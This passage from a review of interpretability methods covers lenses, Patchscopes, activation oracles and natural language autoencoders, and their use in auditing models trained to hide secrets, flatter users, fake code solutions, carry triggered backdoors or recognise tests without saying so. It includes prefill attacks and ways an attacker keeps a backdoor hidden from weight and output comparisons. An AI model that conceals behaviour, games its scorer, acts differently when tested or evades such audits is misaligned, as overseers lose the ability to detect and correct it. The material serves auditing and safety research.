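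The J-lens therefore favours information with a lasting and consistent effect, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes with each word, such as part of speech. In one of the Claude experiments, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". Ostrow and colleagues explain this result by the same bias, since an instruction to keep something in mind should have much the same effect at every position.

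The theory also explains how J-space can strongly affect the output while accounting for little of the variance in activations. Variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, whereas the Jacobian measures how strongly the output responds to a change along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

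The formula holds by definition because the denominators cancel, so the strongest directions must have a high product on the text used to compute $J$. Tests on new text are more informative. In all four open models, the J-lens's main directions scored above random directions on all three factors, and each factor declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. But the directions of greatest variance sometimes had a magnitude comparable to that of the J-lens's main directions.

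Ostrow and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the J-lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. Differences in lag coherence gave the predicted order in all but one case, and differences in context coherence gave noisier results. On the language models, they tested only one layer and one set of fitting texts per model. Their analysis covers the main directions of $J$, not the sparse combinations of token vectors that define J-space.

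If averaging favours information that changes slowly, a different average could bring out features that change from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues propose weighting the effects at successive positions by a wave of chosen frequency before averaging them. So far they have shown this only in the small transformers.

### Missing concepts and noisy layers

A J-lens vector exists only for single tokens, so in a scenario involving blackmail, the lens could show only the fragment "black". For a question whose intermediate step was photosynthesis, it showed "phot". Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's success fell sharply as the concept's name grew from one token to four.

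Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally continue, averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, and adjusted the average for how activations vary in general. This worked about equally well for short and long words, but it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. That is unsurprising, since the lens is built from the contexts that precede a word instead of from what an activation causes. They justify the method with Stein's result, which requires activations to be Gaussian, but activations aren't.

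A list of tokens also lacks structure, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in a reading without any sign of how the model relates them. Some readings made no sense to the researchers, even in the workspace layers. According to the review, the averaging is likely to produce both false positives and missed concepts, and such errors do more harm in interventions, because adding an inaccurate vector also adds its error.

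In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, almost all the readings are noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain something the J-lens can't decode. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They measured the errors caused by treating later layers as linear and activations as Gaussian on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that both errors were larger for layers further from the output.

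One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests that the model itself changes at this depth. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the state followed the blend smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached some point, then switched abruptly to the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so the switch isn't an artefact of that method. The result doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

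### Open models

Anthropic published code for the J-lens, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets anyone try it on open models, with the spider question on a Qwen model as an example. *jspace lenses* provides fitted matrices for five Gemma and Qwen models. *JLence*, an independent implementation that runs on a laptop, covers four smaller models from the same families. Its Jacobians agreed to within 1% to 2% with estimates made by changing activations slightly and measuring the result. This is good evidence that the calculation is correct, but not that the readings reveal intermediate steps.

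Yan and colleagues ran the six sets of prompts on Qwen3-8B with a J-lens fitted to 200 texts. The lens's top ten tokens included an intermediate concept at an average of 18.7 combinations of layer and position. When they built the lens from only the 20% of position pairs with the largest effects, the average rose to 22.1, with gains on every set except multi-step facts. With only the top 1% of pairs, it fell to 16.5. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean the lens is more accurate, because the concept could also appear where the model isn't using it.

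Yan and colleagues also tested how much the lens depends on later positions. Using only each position's effect on itself gave 17.1, and using only the effects on later positions gave 15.0. On this model, then, the lens keeps most of its ability to find concepts without the later positions. The review attributes most of the lens's measured lead over the logit lens on Claude to those positions. The two results are compatible, since Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens in their comparison.

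In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a reader describes testing whether Neuronpedia's J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect a hidden behaviour, silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that uses only word frequencies. This lead was smaller than the reader's preset margin. On control inputs without the behaviour, the lens stayed close to chance, so the false positives predicted in the review did not appear in this test. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models and don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich J-space.

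The intervention evidence is less clear on at least one open model than on Claude. The review describes a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B in which changing the intermediate concept and changing the answer were about equally effective on some prompts. On Claude, the gap between these two interventions was the main evidence that swapping "spider" for "ant" does more than insert part of the new answer. On those Qwen prompts, the swap might do only that.

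## Can a model describe its own hidden states in sentences?

The lenses described so far decode a hidden state with little more than a matrix, and they rank single tokens, although many concepts take several tokens to express. Several groups have instead used a language model as the decoder, because it can write whole sentences and extract information in non-linear ways.

### Moving a state into another prompt

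Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take a state from one run and insert it into a run on a different prompt, which they design to draw out what the state represents. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the procedure would be:

1. Run the model on this source prompt and save the state $h_l$ at the last "the" after layer $l$.
2. Optionally apply a function $f$ to the saved state, such as a trained linear map.
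3. Run a model on a target prompt, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", up to layer $l^*$.
4. Replace the state at "?" with $f(h_l)$ and run the remaining layers.

The repeated pairs make the model more likely to name whatever the inserted state represents. The target prompt mentions neither Miles Davis nor music, so if the model outputs "trumpet", the inserted state must have carried enough information for the remaining layers to produce that word.

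The logit lens is the special case in which $l^*$ is the last layer and $f$ leaves the state unchanged. Only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix come after the replacement, so the wording of the target prompt does not affect the output. If $f$ is a trained affine map instead, the result is the tuned lens. Pal and colleagues' transplants of GPT-J states into unrelated prompts also fit this scheme.

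Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the repetition prompt on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 onwards, it recovered the model's final top token more often than the logit lens did, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In earlier layers it did no better. The prompt also beat a baseline that they labelled "tuned lens" but fitted by least squares, which makes that baseline closer to Yom Din and colleagues' shortcut than to the lens that Belrose and colleagues trained on output distributions.

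Other target prompts produce longer answers. One lists names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the state at "x" with states from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. States from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales. The state from layer 5 produced a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the state from layer 6 produced a description of Diana. The logit lens shows no clear pattern in these early layers.

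Chen, Vondrick and Mao developed SelfIE at about the same time. It similarly inserts a token's hidden state into a prompt to get the model to interpret that state.

Patchscopes can also compete with trained probes. On GPT-J, it was significantly more accurate than a probe on six of twelve tasks, such as naming a country's currency (51% against 18%). However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 generated tokens for any of the 28 target layers, while the probe made only one prediction. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples.

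### What the second run adds

Like the tuned lens, Patchscopes can produce an answer that the inserted state does not yet contain. Their decoder is much more powerful than the tuned lens's because it includes the model's remaining layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those layers.

An inserted state may also be unlike anything the model normally processes at that point. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that an untrained copy of a model wrote nonsense when they gave it a later layer's activation in place of a token embedding. Inserting the state at a later layer avoids this mismatch, but later positions can still access the placeholder's original states in the earlier layers, so the output may describe the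 placeholder. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded "Paris Hilton", the output described hotels at first and the socialite by layer 6. From layer 7, it included "Placeholder for a variable or concept", which describes the placeholder "x".

A strange answer may come from the source model, the target model or the prompt. Goswami and Bompilwar suggest checking whether several target models give the same reading.

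Another check is to compare Patchscopes with the logit lens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer during its written reasoning. Patchscopes agreed with the lens on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In all the remaining 24.4% of steps at middle layers, Patchscopes detected an answer and the lens did not. At the final layer, the lens detected an answer that Patchscopes missed in 1.5% of steps.

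They conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure that rarely raises false alarms. But the disagreements could also be false alarms from Patchscopes, if its extra layers compute answers that the original run had not reached. Their tuned-lens probes agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of classifications, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both methods decode the state without those extra layers.

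### Training the reader

In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed training a model to answer questions about activations. Their dataset, LatentQA, consists of triples of an activation $h$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$. The activations come from conversations in which an instruction gives the assistant a certain personality or constraint. A question might be "What is the assistant's tone?", with the answer "Formal and professional". The instruction determines the right answer, so nobody has to interpret the activation to label it. Training adjusts the verbaliser's weights $\theta$ to make the answers more probable:

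$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(h,q,a)}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid h, q)\big]$$

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this to a broader mixture of about a million examples. They added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task that needs no labels. In that task, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

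The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's state $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

If the placeholder's state has length 10 and the activation has length 500, the added vector has length 10. This scaling lets one oracle read several layers without separate calibration, but it discards any information in the activation's length. Replacing the state instead of adding to it, as Pan and colleagues did, made activations grow excessively during training.

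Oracles can find some secrets that researchers have trained a model to keep, but they always give an answer, even when they have little evidence for it. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

LatentQA works only where researchers already know the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor, $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes the reconstruction error:

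$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser's distribution over descriptions. All activations have length one, so minimizing the error amounts to maximizing the cosine similarity between $h$ and $R(z)$, which is how *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the objective.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. For each activation, it samples several descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a lower reconstruction error more probable.

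This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. Both models therefore start with supervised training on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point also helps keep the verbaliser's text readable. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the two models had probably not developed a private code.

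Like the tuned lens's translators, NLAs can transfer between related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they lose little explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model.

The reconstructor also makes causal tests possible. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that change the model's output, but adding a "mouse" direction might produce "mouse" whether or not the original description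 was right.

Another of their tests avoids that problem. They asked the model for an odd number, while its system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention any number. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

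### Reading the activation or recovering the prompt

A verbaliser could give good answers without learning anything about the model's processing. Activations contain a lot of information about the input, so the verbaliser could recover the text from them and answer using its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with baselines that had no access to activations, using questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks.

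| What the answering model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, after LatentQA training | 64% | 61% |
| One activation, through Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Only the input text | 64% | 68% |

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's layer-15 activations and gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama, whose accuracy also averaged 64%. These tasks therefore can't show whether a verbaliser reads anything beyond the input.

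For a stricter test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then prompted them about those people without including the answers. The verbaliser had not seen the biographies, so it would have to get the facts from the activations. When the attributes were invented too, both methods scored zero on all six questions. When the attributes were real but shuffled among the people, the LatentQA-trained verbaliser scored at most 8% on any question. Patchscopes reached 27% on favourite board games, which they attribute to many guesses from a short list.

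They also reversed the test, using a verbaliser that had learned the invented world and a target model that had not. A faithful reading should have found nothing, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the verbaliser was describing facts that were not in the target model.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Given only a person's name, their open-model oracles answered 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the choice of training tasks made no clear difference to its result. Recovering the prompt would yield only a name, so the improvement on the open models is evidence that the oracles read some information about the person from the hidden states. The improvement is small,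 but the facts may have been hard to find. In Li and colleagues' related test, linear probes averaged only 25%, and Karvonen and colleagues' fine-tuned models fell almost to chance when asked about the same facts in yes/no questions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text recovery among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes using better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injected signal.

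Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLA descriptions cannot reproduce the full input because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. But the descriptions sometimes quote the input, and a partial copy may be enough to answer a question. The researchers acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably do well on their quantitative tests.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide better evidence that descriptions add something beyond the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text itself. Descriptions that merely copied the text should not have helped. The verbaliser may still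 have inferred these traits from fragments of text it recovered, since its warm start trains it to comment on features such as genre and style. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain clues to these traits.

The evidence is less favourable for predicting how a model would behave under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

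### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A false description can still give low reconstruction error. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude supplied deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, the resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one. Yet a Claude model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

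A few accurate details may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when told to make everything else up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which describes the last token, explained 67% of the variance. Alternatively, the false claims may depend on the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, the phrase disappeared within 100 training steps.

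The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, but 36% of its claims about themes and 76% of its claims about details were wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. Longer training may not help. After the first 100 steps in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions became less informative about historical period and about methods for solving maths problems, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

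These error rates apply to claims about the text, which are easier to check than claims about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more mentions of being tested in descriptions from evaluation prompts than in those from ordinary use, and the mentions tended to become less frequent when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the states encoded only the artificial style of the prompts. The descriptions may therefore reflect a real difference between the states but wrongly present it as a belief.

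## Do these tools reveal behaviour that a model hides?

A verbaliser that gets many details wrong could still be valuable if it led an investigator to something the model conceals. To test this, researchers train a model, called a model organism, to have a secret or an odd habit and to deny it. They then ask an investigator who doesn't know the answer to find it, with and without a given tool, to measure how much the tool helps. The investigator is usually another language model, which can repeat the task hundreds of times. Researchers compare white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

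### A secret word

The logit lens should do well when the secret is a single word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a word, such as "smile", without saying it. Such a model has to represent the word internally to give sensible hints, and the logit lens often gave the word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers.

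*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared the lens with other methods on three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a secret word. The second followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refused to reveal them. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange, with or without the lens's top tokens from a middle layer.

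On ordinary questions, these tokens clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Tokens from the original model, before it learned the secret, barely helped, so the improvement came from what the model had learned. The lens was less useful when the question asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain little about the secret for the lens to decode.

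Prefill attacks worked best on these direct questions, and they don't need the model's activations. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling the model's reply or the user's next message uncovered the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Almost no method uncovered the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Prefilling worked notably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

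In an earlier draft, white-box methods had looked much better on the secret-word models. Cywiński and colleagues had trained those models without any unrelated conversations, which biased their activations towards the secret. They judged the results unrealistic and retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as data about the secret.

### Fifty-six models, fourteen behaviours

Few worrying behaviours can be named in a single word. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples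 of discreet answers alone or a tougher method that also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses after each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each model and tool.

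With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. Success rose to 58.0% when the target model continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when it continued prefilled replies. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, these techniques were no better than chat alone.

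The white-box tools included the logit lens, activation oracles, steering, and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into learned features. Their effect depended on how the model had been trained. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same milder training, they made almost no difference. On models with the tougher training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Some of this drop may come from the tools' settings, which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned on 12 of the models with the milder training.

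The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, activation oracles in 14, and two of the black-box tools in 15. No white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Having the model write the user's messages exposed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions with milder training, because the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic.

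A tool can reveal useful evidence even when the investigator's success rate is low. On a model that faked its programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Tools can also mislead the investigator. Steering models towards honesty produced false admissions of faults, and success fell to 22.3% as the investigator pursued them. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent using it, and a better investigator might learn more from the same output.

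### How training changes what a lens can find

The differences between AuditBench's models suggest that a planted behaviour may be easy or hard to read because of how researchers planted it. If so, a tool's score is weak evidence of how well it would read behaviours that arise by themselves.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this on models with about a billion parameters. They chose three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a quirk might otherwise be easier to find just because it was stronger.

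In six of the methods, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on new data. In the seventh and most realistic, they altered the data for a stage of the model's original training, so that it learned the quirk along with its other preferences. They trained another 96 models to imitate the answers of models that showed the quirks.

Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those trained with the most realistic method. The average was 16.3% for models that had learned by imitating the trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant a quirk often has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the activations. An imitator is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may learn the quirk without these traces.

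They tested the logit lens and the J-lens by decoding the difference between a trained model's activations and the original model's. The score was the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens. For both lenses, scores varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. The logit lens generally did worse when applied to the trained model's activations alone, and an auditor of a new commercial model may have no suitable original to compare it with.

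Adding unrelated data, which Cywiński and colleagues had used to make their models more realistic, had no consistent effect on oracle accuracy here. With equal amounts of related and unrelated data, accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

Training can also damage a model in ways that make lenses seem less effective than they are. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that some published test models had lost much of their general ability. One of the cake-baking models repeated itself in ordinary conversation, although it showed its quirk as often as a model that chatted normally. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens tended to work better on the more capable ones. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.61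 with the quality of chat answers.

They found a similar pattern in 80 models that followed hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. When they retrained each model with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general ability improved most. These are only correlations, and the training method could affect both general ability and how well the lens works.

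The J-lens showed no such general pattern. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models with planted biases about gender, age or race. Among the models with a gender bias, those with better chat quality produced fewer bias-related tokens under the J-lens (correlation −0.40). Among those with a racial bias, models with higher medical accuracy produced more (correlation 0.49). So when a result comes from a damaged or narrowly trained model, we can't assume that a healthier model would be easier to read.

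### Comparing a model with its original

Comparing a model with its original version is a natural way to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger switches on, so ordinary conversation may never reveal it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports tests on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of which made the model mention whales in its answers whenever a prompt contained «DEPLOY-7».

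The researchers compared each suspect model with its original in three ways. They looked for tokens that had become more likely on ordinary text, decoded the average change in activations on such text, and decoded the main directions of change in the weights that write to the residual stream. None of these comparisons requires knowing the trigger.

They decoded with the logit lens, the J-lens and a newer version of the J-lens, the J++ lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) designed the J++ lens to reduce noise in the average Jacobian. It groups similar activations, computes an average for each group, and combines the averages with learned weights that mostly discard groups with poor readings.

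The table shows the best rank of any whale-related token among 72,558 candidates. For the methods that decode layers, the rank comes from a list that combines layers 8 to 31.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on ordinary prompts | Reordered weights | Changes only to weights that read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
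| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Activations, J++ lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Written weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Written weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Written weights, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

Comparing output probabilities detects the ordinary backdoor as well as any lens does. An attacker can defeat this comparison by penalizing whale words during training whenever the trigger is absent, as in the third column. Examining the weight changes still reveals the backdoor, but an attacker can prevent this either by reordering and rescaling the network's hidden units, which doesn't change what the network computes, or by training only the weights that read from the residual stream. No single method detects the backdoor under both kinds of attack.

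Decoding weight changes with the J++ lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the study's 12 main settings, which include the versions trained to leave no trace. The ordinary J-lens rarely improved the combined ranking over the logit lens, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

One of the 11 successes was not evidence of a backdoor. The researchers had also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The high ranking reflected a change in how the model refuses, which training caused whether or not a trigger could switch refusals off.

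Real audits would be harder than these tests. The score requires a target word chosen in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognize the suspicious word in a long list. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and a smaller share might produce a weaker signal. Even if "whale" ranked first, the cause could be harmless training on marine biology.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

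A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually check whether its written reasoning mentions being tested, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from two Claude models. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of tests, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

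Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it classified a prompt as a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol gave them a label for each prompt. They tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools built on the original model, which had not been trained to use the symbol. The table shows the AUROC for predictions from activations just before the model started its reasoning. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

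| Prompts | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

All three methods were close to chance on Triggers, a set of prompts for studying evaluation awareness. The figures also overstate the methods' performance, because each column shows the best version found in the tests. For the J-lens, that was the best of 22 ways to score evaluation-related words. Another word list, labelled as Anthropic's, had a median of only 0.53. On BBH, the prompts' opening word, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol almost perfectly, so a method could score well by detecting the format.

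The symbol is an imperfect label. It often appeared on exam-like questions and seldom on harmful requests, even though the original model sometimes said it suspected a test when it received such requests. A lens that fails to detect what the symbol marks might therefore be missing only a learned reaction to exam formats, not a thought about being tested. But the symbol depends on more than format, because telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the symbol's frequency to below 1% on every prompt set where Donnelly and colleagues report this test, including the exam questions.

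### From audits to monitors

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two models with planted misaligned behaviour. According to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, while "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model disposed to write malicious code. An auditor could learn more about the models' aims from these words than from a list of likely next tokens. But the readings came from prompts that brought out the behaviour, and an auditor who didn't know about the behaviour would first have to find such prompts.

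Black-box methods have done better in most of these comparisons, but their advantage may not last. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that models may do more of their reasoning internally, where people can't check it by reading outputs. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore considers white-box monitoring increasingly urgent.

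Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team increasingly needs to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in deployment. This is especially hard when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a hidden harmful aim, and a monitor flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of all others. It would flag about 111 harmless conversations for every harmful one it caught. The monitor could help people choose which conversations to check more closely, but if they acted on its flags alone, they would almost always be acting on a false alarm.

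## Do the logit lens and its successors count as mechanistic interpretability?

An auditor can act on a lens reading without knowing how the model arrived at it, but mechanistic interpretability, the research field most closely associated with these tools, aims to explain how. Whether the tools belong to the field depends on its definition. They all do if any study of a model's internals qualifies, but none does by itself if only a complete causal explanation qualifies. Neel Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, called its definition an "annoyingly fuzzy question" in an interview on AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast.

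### From compiled program to source code

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output but don't show how the network computes that output. The logit lens also appeared in 2020, outside the Circuits project.

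Some of the Circuits researchers later moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. There, in 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, describing it as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of a transformer, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah extends the analogy by comparing the network's weights to the compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it.

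By this definition, a list of tokens at layer 20 is at most a clue. It is like a text printout of part of a running program's memory, which may contain the word "trumpet" but not the instructions that put it there.

Elhage and colleagues' own method shows what a fuller account looks like. They start with a transformer that has one layer of attention heads, no feed-forward blocks and no normalization. They then expand its logits into a sum over paths from input to output. At position $i$, this gives

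$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Here $W_E t_j$ is the embedding of the token at position $j$, $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight with which head $h$ attends to that position, and $W^h_{OV}$ is the matrix the head applies to what it copies. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. In the second term, the product $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. For example, one entry is how much attending to "Davis" raises the logit for "trumpet". The attention weights come from a similar product of weight matrices, so a researcher can trace this small model's predictions back to the input tokens.

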